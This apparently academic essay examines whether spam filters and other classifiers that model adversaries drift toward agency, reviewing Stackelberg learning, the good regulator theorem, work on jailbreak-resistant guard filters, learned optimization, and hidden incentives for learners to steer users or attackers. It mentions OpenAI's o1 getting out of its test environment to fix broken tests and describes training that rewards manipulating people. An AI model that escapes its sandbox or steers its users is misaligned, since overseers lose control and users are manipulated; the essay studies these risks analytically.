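RAD keeps every disguise it has added, whereas each imitation in the repeated game of 2004 learned only from the latest mail. Keeping the old disguises guarantees that, when RAD stops, the training data contain the attacker's best response to the final classifier. Suppose the data include one spam message and three disguises of it, with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The attacker will send one of these four, so he can't cause a loss above 0.4, and the total training loss of 0.8 is a safe upper limit. Li and Vorobeychik warn that the guarantee disappears if the method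 removes old disguises or gives them less weight.

It also fails if real attackers find better disguises than the simulated one does. Finding the best disguise is NP-hard for many attacker models, so Li and Vorobeychik use a simple search from many random starting points. They report that RAD was considerably robust when the test attacker differed from the training attacker.

They also developed an exact method that solves the Stackelberg game as a mixed-integer program. It clearly outperformed an ordinary support vector machine and two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's game, though the attacker was the budget-limited kind it was designed for. RAD performed nearly as well and can handle thousands of features, whereas the exact method can handle only dozens.

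RAD is hard to place on the scale of content because its retraining loop needs only the attacker's response to each classifier. Li and Vorobeychik calculate that response from the attacker's goals, but a response map fitted to past attacks could replace the calculation.

### Filters that write down an intention

Many companies put a filter in front of a language model to block harmful requests. People get past these filters by hiding a request inside a story or role-play, so the wording alone can mislead. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) train filters to write down what the user is trying to achieve before deciding whether the request is harmful.

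They first trained a classifier to find difficult prompts, meaning those it gave a 35 to 65 percent probability of being harmful. For 1,275 of these, people wrote a one-sentence description of the user's intent and judged whether the request was harmful. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A model trained to write the intent before the label did clearly better than one trained to write only the label. Ferrao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train and compare two filters that both wrote an intent. They rewarded one for the correct format and label, and the other also for matching the human description of the intent, as judged by another language model. This second filter had the highest average F-measure on five safety benchmarks of all the systems they tested, including much larger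 general-purpose models. Accurate intents therefore seem to add to the benefit of writing an intent at all.

The comparison with the largest models is less certain, because Ferrao and colleagues tried several prompt formats with the open models but only one with the closed ones. The judge was also imperfect. It agreed with an expert 74 percent of the time on whether to reject an intent, while two people agreed with each other 80 percent of the time.

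One step in their work comes close to the test proposed above. They had a filter write several intents for the same prompt, then had it label the prompt again with each intent held fixed. Some mistaken intents flipped the label. The prompt and the weights stayed the same, so the change in the stated intent must have caused the flip. These filters pass the test, and they use the intent each time they label an input.

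But a sentence about intent contains much less than the spammer's decision problem in the 2004 filter. It leaves out what the user would give up to succeed, what he believes the filter will block, and how he would rephrase a refused request. The 2004 filter uses the spammer's payoffs to predict his disguises, while these filters use the intent to judge a request that has already arrived.

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to the chatbot itself, training it to work out the intent behind an instruction before it responds. Another language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the training examples. For disguised requests, GPT-4.1 was given the harmful request behind each one, so it could explain the intent without having to infer it.

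LR-GUARD, a filter described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), is harder to classify. It compares the strongest safe and unsafe interpretations of a prompt, using numbers instead of words. It has eight internal slots for the safe interpretation, eight for the unsafe one and sixteen for weighing them. It computes these afresh for each prompt, but there is no written intent for a tester to replace. The tester would have to alter the numbers in the slots, after working out what they mean. The numbers may represent two readings of a text without representing anyone's goals.

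### Looking inside trained networks

Interpretability research tries to find out what the numbers inside a network represent. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) studied how four language models process harmful and harmless prompts. Each layer of these models turns one long list of numbers into another. For each layer, they found the direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then measured how far each prompt lay along it. Harmful prompts moved steadily farther along these directions from layer to layer, while harmless ones showed no consistent trend.

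A tiny classifier that used seven statistics of this movement averaged an F-measure of 89.3 across eight benchmarks with the best of the four language models, and between 84.7 and 86.3 with the other three. The best of four separate guard models averaged 87.8, so the tiny classifier's advantage depends on the language model.

Mohammad and Bayazıt interpret the movement as harmful intent becoming clearer in later layers. But they chose the directions using labels that record only whether a prompt is harmful, so two harmful prompts from people with different goals could lie equally far along these directions. They also measured the language models' internal numbers without changing them, so their results don't show that the models use the directions to decide anything.

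No published study appears to have found a representation of an attacker's goals, costs or beliefs inside a trained spam filter or guard model. To find one, researchers would have to identify the numbers inside the model that seem to represent the sender's goal, change them while keeping the message the same, and check that the label changes as it should for a sender with the new goal.

### Does good control require a model?

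This lack of evidence would matter less if a theorem guaranteed that every optimal defense contains a model of the attacker. The best-known candidate is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's (1970) *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

In their setting, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator takes an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. Regulation is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by its entropy:

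$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Suppose 60 percent of mail is legitimate, and a filter delivers all of it but blocks only 90 percent of spam. The filter classifies 96 percent of mail correctly, and the entropy of the outcome (right or wrong) is about 0.24 bits. If the filter blocked all spam, the entropy would be zero.

The proof generalizes this example. If a regulator sometimes produces different outcomes from the same state, it can lower the entropy by always producing whichever of them is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome from each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator can drop all but one. Its action is then a function of the state, $R = h(S)$, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

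This requirement is weak. A filter that blocks all spam and delivers everything else meets it, but so does one that delivers all spam and blocks everything else, because being wrong every time is as predictable as being right every time. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, though they regard these as unnecessarily complex.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. In his view, the proof shows that an optimal regulator without needless randomness behaves as if it had worked out the system's state and then acted on it, but not that it does this internally. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state directly, so it has nothing to work out.

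In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and only later learns which decision it has to make. Suppose a filter must summarize a message before it receives the penalty for blocking legitimate mail. With the three penalties from the 2004 experiments, it should block the message if the odds of spam exceed 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5 respectively, so the summary must record which of four ranges the odds fall in. If the two kinds of error could have any relative weight, the summary would have to record the exact odds.

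Wentworth assumes that the regulator decides optimally and stores as little information as it can. He also assumes that the possible later decisions are varied enough that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one decision has a different best answer. He proves that the summary the regulator stores is then equivalent to the full set of probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) builds on an earlier step of his argument and allows for randomness in the outcome.

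An ordinary spam filter doesn't meet Wentworth's conditions. It has the whole message when it acts, it acts immediately, and its penalties are fixed, so it only has to compute whether the odds of spam are above a single threshold.

A mail provider that studies a spammer now and chooses a new filter next month comes closer to needing a model of him, because it has to remember something it learned. But if two goals would lead him to respond to filters in the same way, they call for the same filter, so a minimal summary would not distinguish them. The repaired theorem therefore requires a model of the spammer's responses, not his goals, unless a later decision depends directly on the goals.

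Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, get a broader result from a looser definition of a model. If a system can keep itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as information comes in. These beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices and may be trivial. A filter could satisfy this theorem without representing anything specific about spammers.

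### General agents and single decisions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) rejects the 1970 theorem as evidence for internal models, since a regulator that takes the same action in every state could satisfy it. The paper's own theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. It defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

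The theorem assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, with probabilities that don't change over time. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal made of one or more steps. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is a true probability, anyone who can observe how the agent acts under different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

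$$\lvert\hat{P} - P\rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, suppose that adding reviewers makes a spammer pause his campaign with probability 0.3, and that he always comes back. An observer lets the agent choose between two goals. It achieves the first if the spammer pauses at most $r$ times in 100 trials, and the second if he pauses more than $r$ times. The agent's first action reveals its choice. A perfect agent chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is 20 and "at most $r$" when $r$ is 40. It switches when $r$ is about 30, so the observer can infer the probability of 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little earlier or later. Each trial takes two steps, one for adding reviewers and one for the spammer's reaction. With the agent's first action, that makes 201 steps. For $n = 201$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula limits the error to about 0.05.

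The agent in this example must know how often the spammer pauses, but it doesn't need to know why. The theorem therefore requires something like a response map, but only because the spammer is part of the environment the agent must control.

The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that judges one message at a time. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals concern only the next state, it can act optimally without its behavior revealing anything about the probabilities. It needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. For example, if the two errors are equally bad, a filter should block a message whether the probability of spam is 60 percent or 99 percent. An ordinary classifier also has a single fixed goal, whereas the proof compares an agent's choices under many goals. A classifier may still contain a model, but it doesn't need one to perform optimally.

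*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or can't see the full state. It requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two goals gets at least half the best possible chance of success without revealing which is easier. Cifuentes also proves a version for non-random agents that need to handle far fewer goals, but these goals still take many steps.

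The result for hidden states covers goals that refer to those states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent need not know the underlying environment. This exception matters for spam because a provider's goals mostly concern the mail it receives, and the provider can't observe a spammer's motives.

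## Whether modeling an opponent makes a narrow service an agent

Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent that can pursue many long-range goals must have a model of its surroundings. It doesn't follow that a system with a model is an agent. A weather model, for example, predicts storms but doesn't act on its predictions. But spammers, unlike storms, have goals and make plans, and a filter that can infer a spammer's plan may have some of the abilities it needs to make its own.

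### Three definitions of agency

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) compares ways of predicting what a system will do. An alarm clock is easiest to predict from its design, since it will ring at the time set on its dial. For a person or a chess computer, it usually works better to take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior this method predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay put predicts only what everyone already knew.

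The Stackelberg classifier from the one-point game multiplies whatever number it receives by 2. Someone who knows this can't predict its output any better by also supposing that it wants its predictions to be correct. A user who can't see a real spam filter's weights might predict its behavior fairly well by supposing that it wants to block spam, but the same supposition would work for a filter trained without any model of the attacker.

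Dennett also gives a reason to deny that such a classifier has beliefs about attackers. A thermostat's control mechanism would work just as well attached to a water tank, so nothing in it concerns heat in particular. A device with several ways of sensing and responding to cold would suit fewer other jobs. The classifier's weight of 2 is like the simple thermostat, because it would work equally well in a problem with no attacker.

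The training process is a better candidate for an agent. Suppose an observer treats it as a player that wants small errors and that believes the attacker wants a prediction of 0 and $\gamma$ is 4. The observer can then predict that the process will choose a weight of 2, without knowing its algorithm. Dennett makes a similar point about a stockbroker who orders 500 shares by telephone. An observer who tracked only his finger movements would miss that countless other movements could have placed the same order.

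Even so, an observer who knows what error the program minimizes can make the same prediction without mentioning beliefs. This weakens the case under one wording of Dennett's criterion, quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), that requires the intentional stance to be the most efficient way of predicting the system. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett instead considers whether talk of what a system wants reveals something its behaviors share that an account of their mechanisms would not, as it can for the many ways an animal seeks food. The training process seems to fail this test, since one procedure accounts for everything it does. A mail provider that responds to a spam campaign by retraining its filter, limiting new accounts and hiring reviewers would pass, because only the purpose connects these measures.

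In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse that can step left or right on ice. It slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter lowers the 0.9 to 0.1 and lets the mouse find out, the mouse will start stepping left. It will also switch if the ice gets so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. To check that the mouse switches to get the cheese, the experimenter can make the cheese equally likely to be on either side. The mouse should then stop responding to changes in the ice.

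A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent. They treat most reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, the same way.

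The Stackelberg classifier gets the same split verdict. If $\gamma$ rises from 4 to 16, the deployed classifier keeps its weight of 2 and predicts 1.6 when the true value is 1. Given the new $\gamma$, its training process would produce a weight of about 1.07, which gives the correct prediction. The training process would get the same verdict without the attacker model, because an ordinary spam filter's training process also adapts, for example when its engineers raise the penalty for blocking legitimate mail. Modeling the attacker lets the training process also adapt to changes in how attackers respond.

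A learner that commits first also raises a difficulty for the definition, because it gains from the attacker's reaction to its whole rule rather than from the effect of any one decision. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which an agent can influence its own payoff only in this way, and their algorithm for finding agents misses that agent. Their proof assumes that agents don't exploit such influence, but a Stackelberg leader does. The algorithm could still detect a filter, because the filter's labels also affect the learner's payoff directly, but the proof no longer guarantees a correct result.

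*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that whether the algorithm finds an agent depends on how someone draws the model. The algorithm finds an agent in one version of an example but not in another that describes essentially the same situation. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables. An analyst modeling the filter will find an agent only if the model includes the weekly retraining. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

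In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. In their view, neural networks that classify images generally aren't optimizers either, and the optimizer is the algorithm that trained them.

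By this definition, the training process of the Stackelberg classifier is an optimizer, but the deployed classifier isn't. The 2004 spam filter is harder to categorize. While it runs, it searches for the way a spammer would disguise his mail, using an explicit objective. But that objective is the spammer's, and the filter uses the result only as a prediction when it chooses between two labels. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

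| Definition | Deployed Stackelberg classifier | Its training process |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable as a rational agent (Dennett) | Barely, like a thermostat | Somewhat |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Yes, if it gets the new information |
| Searches internally for an objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | Yes |

The verdicts on agency would be the same for a filter trained without a model of an attacker. If modeling an opponent makes a filter more like an agent, it must do so by changing what training produces.

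### The argument for a step toward agency

The argument that it does so has five premises:

1. Adaptive attackers reward a learner that anticipates them.
2. Anticipating them well requires representing their goals and plans.
3. Machinery that plans for a simulated opponent can also plan for the system itself.
4. Training selects systems that reuse the machinery in this way.
5. The resulting service pursues ends beyond its task.

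Good evidence supports the first premise, since both the 2004 filter and the logistic Stackelberg filter clearly beat counterparts that didn't model the attacker. The main objection is that anticipation can backfire if the learner's model of the attacker is wrong, as happened in the one-point game. But this makes good anticipation more valuable, so it doesn't count against the premise.

The second premise is too strong, because a learner needs to know only how attackers respond to each filter to choose the best one, and it can estimate those responses by experiment. Knowing the attackers' goals helps with untried filters and with spammers who bluff, and the guard filters that Ferrao and colleagues trained did better when the filters wrote down the user's intent. So there is evidence that representing goals often helps, but not that good defense requires it.

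The third premise comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who suggest that a system able to reason about optimization can likely reuse the same machinery to optimize. People optimize, so a system that predicts them may need something like this machinery. Chess programs show that the reuse is possible, since one search procedure can look for both the program's best moves and its opponent's. But programmers built it that way, and the premise is conjecture for learned classifiers. Both sides in chess also choose the same kind of move. A spam filter, by contrast, chooses whether to block or deliver a message, and a routine that finds the words a spammer can most easily add to an advertisement is no use for that choice. It might be useful to an automated security system that can also write replies, close accounts and change rules.

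For the fourth premise, Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on producing a system that does $x$ bits of searching for itself each time it runs. It spends the rest on tuning the system's behavior directly, divided among $N$ kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Each situation then receives

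$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x) = x^2$, so the best $x$ is $N/2$, where $N$ is the number of kinds of situation. With two kinds, the best system does 1 bit of searching, and each situation gets 5,000.5 bits, compared with 5,000 without searching. With 100 kinds, it does 50 bits of searching, and each situation gets 125 bits, compared with 100. Training therefore favors internal search when situations vary greatly.

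Spammers' constant new disguises don't necessarily mean a large $N$, because $N$ counts only situations that need different policies, and one set of weights can handle many disguises. Filters also have to run fast, and Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for short running times to make learned search less likely. They suggest restricting tasks to avoid it, and sorting mail is a very restricted task. But they also list modeling people among the things that make learned search more likely. Adversarial classification combines a restricted task with modeling people, and no experiment shows which matters more. Hubinger and colleagues say their model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions, so this premise is conjecture too.

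Even if training produced a filter that searched for ways to meet an objective, that objective might be to label mail correctly, and the fifth premise requires a different one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it encounters a blue door. A filter trained to reduce complaints might have learned to block any sender whose mail draws complaints, including a bank that sends unwelcome but legitimate notices. That objective would be mistaken, but it would still concern mail. To pursue goals outside its task, the filter would need both such goals and outputs that could advance them.

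More general systems give the fifth premise better support. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 is a general language model that could plan and carry out a series of actions. The example shows that a system with a task may take steps its developers didn't intend, but not that modeling opponents was the cause or that a classifier with two possible outputs would develop the same way.

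### Predicting attackers and steering them

A system can affect attackers without having plans of its own. A lock, for example, deters burglars but contains no model of them. The 2004 filter does predict how spammers will disguise their mail, but it doesn't choose its labels to change what they do next.

The learner in a Stackelberg game both predicts and steers the attacker, since it chooses its commitment for the effect on the attacker. With the 51 percent reviewer schedule, the engineer who worked out the number is steering the spammer, and the script only follows the schedule. The harder case is a learning system that starts to steer attackers without an engineer asking it to.

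Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how its developers score it. Suppose the spammer in the reviewer game reacts a day late, sending spam only if the learner didn't use reviewers the day before. Using reviewers then lowers the learner's payoff by 1 today and raises it by 2 tomorrow. If the developers score each day's choice only by that day's payoff, the learner does best to run the filter alone, and it gets 1 a day. If they score the total over many days, it does best to use reviewers every day, and it gets 2 a day.

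Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested learning algorithms on a game with this structure, in which the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Doubling their rewards and adding 2 gives the payoffs of the reviewer game, where cooperating corresponds to using reviewers and defecting to running the filter alone. The learner's objective was to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect.

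They call an incentive present if a behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn that behavior more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had. Here the incentive to cooperate is present, and scoring each step separately should hide it. The scoring did hide it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the learners defected almost every time.

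This changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It trains many learners side by side and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. In the reviewer game, a learner that has been using reviewers scores 2 on the day of the comparison, and one that has been running the filter alone scores 1. The tuning procedure copies the first learner, although that learner would have scored 3 that day by dropping the reviewers.

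The tuning procedure could favor cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it was exploiting a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is benefiting from that. They found the same effect without a tuning procedure in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, although its settings gave no weight to future rewards.

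A second test used prediction, which is closer to classification. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best predictions were 0 and 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly 0 on the next round and therefore easy to predict. Doing this raised the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round but lowered it in the next. Ordinary training did not lead the learner to do this, but population-based training with large populations often did.

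These learners had no model of an opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the whole policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. The incentive to influence future data came from the way the developers selected learners, so leaving out an opponent model doesn't prevent a system from influencing it.

Something similar could happen at a mail provider. Suppose it runs 20 filters on separate groups of users and each month copies the ones with the fewest errors. A filter that blocks newsletters resembling spam until their senders give up will make fewer errors in later months, because it no longer has to classify those newsletters. The monthly comparison would favor this filter, even though nobody intended that result and the filter didn't plan it.

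A learner scored on long-run losses may also gain by probing attackers. Suppose it could relax one rule for a day, let through ten extra spam messages, and learn from the attackers' response how to stop five more a day from then on. The trial is a loss if only that day counts, but over 30 days it stops a net 5 × 29 − 10 = 135 messages. The learner can gain by misleading attackers for the same reason. A spammer might send himself a test message in a disguise that the learner already recognizes. Delivering it is an error when judged alone, but the spammer may then trust the disguise and send 1,000 more messages, all of which the learner can block.

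Scoring one input at a time removes these reasons if nothing else in the system's development rewards later results. The learner then treats incoming mail as given and gets no credit for changing later mail. It also misses the benefits of deterrence, which in the reviewer game are worth more than a point a day.

A system that uses a learned model of people can still steer them. Researchers had proposed having a news recommender maximize the clicks predicted by a model of its user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often train such a model on past clicks. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. Under their definition, the recommender may therefore be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The same applies to a learner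 that fits a response map to past attacks and picks the filter with the best predicted result. It doesn't apply if an engineer writes down a model of the attacker and never refits it.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, in which showing an article raised users' interest in its topic and could drive other users away. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained this way changed their users more, but only when accuracy was above 60 percent. Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so the results show that a training method can amplify them, but not how large they are in practice.

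They proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner accepts a worse result now to improve tomorrow's data, the benefit goes to whichever learner takes its place. This reduced unwanted behavior in the two small tests nearly to the level of ordinary training, though cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still reached 20 percent with ten learners and a comparison after every step. Context swapping didn't work well in the news simulation. It also assumes that the copies don't influence one another. A mail provider could rotate filters among groups of users, but a spammer who writes to all the groups would carry the effects of one group's filter into the others.

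### Can adaptation stay outside the service?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones, could do everything people might want from a single general agent. His proposal relies on keeping development separate from use. Sotala (2020) summarizes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Some agents fit this description, such as one that learns a game in separate episodes. A filter could therefore be an agent in some limited sense and still be a service, as long as its task stayed bounded.

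Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but its task is still to turn one text into another. It can know a great deal about people without having plans for them. By the same reasoning, a spam filter could know a lot about spammers and use that knowledge only to label mail.

He also argues that a separate development process has practical advantages. A manufacturer of self-driving cars can pool the experience of its whole fleet, train new software centrally and test it before release. With $N$ cars, it collects experience $N$ times as fast as with one, and no car has to learn individually. Similarly, when a new disguise appears in a few accounts, a mail provider can retrain its filter on those messages and protect every account with the next release, so the deployed filter doesn't need to learn. Drexler expects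 such development to select against off-task activity, which wastes computing power. This is an objection to the premise that training selects for planning, but it holds only if the off-task activity doesn't also improve the filter's score.

The gap between releases matters most in an adversarial setting. If a filter changes once a week, scammers using the scam-writing toolkit that Udinmwen described have a week to work against the same filter. Drexler accepts that competition will favor direct AI control where speed is critical, such as in missile defense and financial trading. He expects people to keep control of strategy, since they have time to choose among options that AI systems suggest. On this view, software should decide whether to block each message, and people should decide how much legitimate mail the provider is willing to lose.

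Drexler also argues that optimizing an adviser for the results its clients get creates an incentive to manipulate their decisions, but that optimizing it for the results each action would have if the client took it need not. The difference is like that between scoring a filter on all the mail it causes to arrive and scoring it on the mail that has arrived. He also warns that linked services could develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended, and says there is no clear boundary between agents and non-agents. A filter linked to a system that collects complaints and a system that retrains the filter might be such a combination.

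Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to giving answers will lose out to systems that act. One reason is that human review limits speed. If review takes up half the time of each trading decision, better software can at most double the speed. The other reason is that choosing actions helps a system learn, because it can pick the most informative examples, use more computation on hard cases, and run experiments. Attackers who reverse engineer classifiers also gain from choosing their queries.

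Branwen adds that an agent can always do what a tool does by giving answers and taking no other action, so it should do at least as well once it has enough data to learn when acting helps. Adversaries complicate this argument because they can influence a filter that learns from live traffic, either by poisoning its training data or by responding falsely, as the bluffing spammer did. A filter that can't learn during use is safe from this until its next update, when engineers can check the data.

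Branwen says that competition in markets and war will penalize a lack of agency. He gives the example of Go programs trained only on records of human games, which may respond badly to strategies so poor that no person would play them, while a program that has explored the game or trained against adversaries will have learned the right response. This is a good reason to expose a system to attackers during development, but not to make the deployed system an agent, because adversarial training of the kind Li and Vorobeychik used produces an ordinary classifier.

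Branwen's strongest example for a mail provider is Google Maps, which others had cited as an example of a mere tool. It suggests routes, and drivers who follow them change the traffic. Google observes the new traffic, tests variations on its users, and keeps those that increase use. Branwen concludes that Google Maps may be a "secret agent" with a hidden reward function. YouTube went further when it began training its recommender by reinforcement learning. The work's lead author reported the site's largest single-launch improvement in two years, and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state".

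The same description could apply to a spam filter if its provider keeps changing it according to how users and spammers react. Drexler's separation can keep the deployed filter simple, but retraining, experiments and filter selection still form a loop that adapts to its effects on people. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, that loop would probably be an agent, whether or not any part of it models a spammer's goals.

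The provider can limit what the loop learns to do. If it selects filters by their accuracy on recorded mail, instead of by complaints in the months after release, driving senders away gives a filter no advantage. In the reviewer game, the provider would then give up deterrence and accept 1 point a day, unless someone works out the 51 percent schedule and decides to use it. Only that person, not the filter, would need a model of what the spammer wants.
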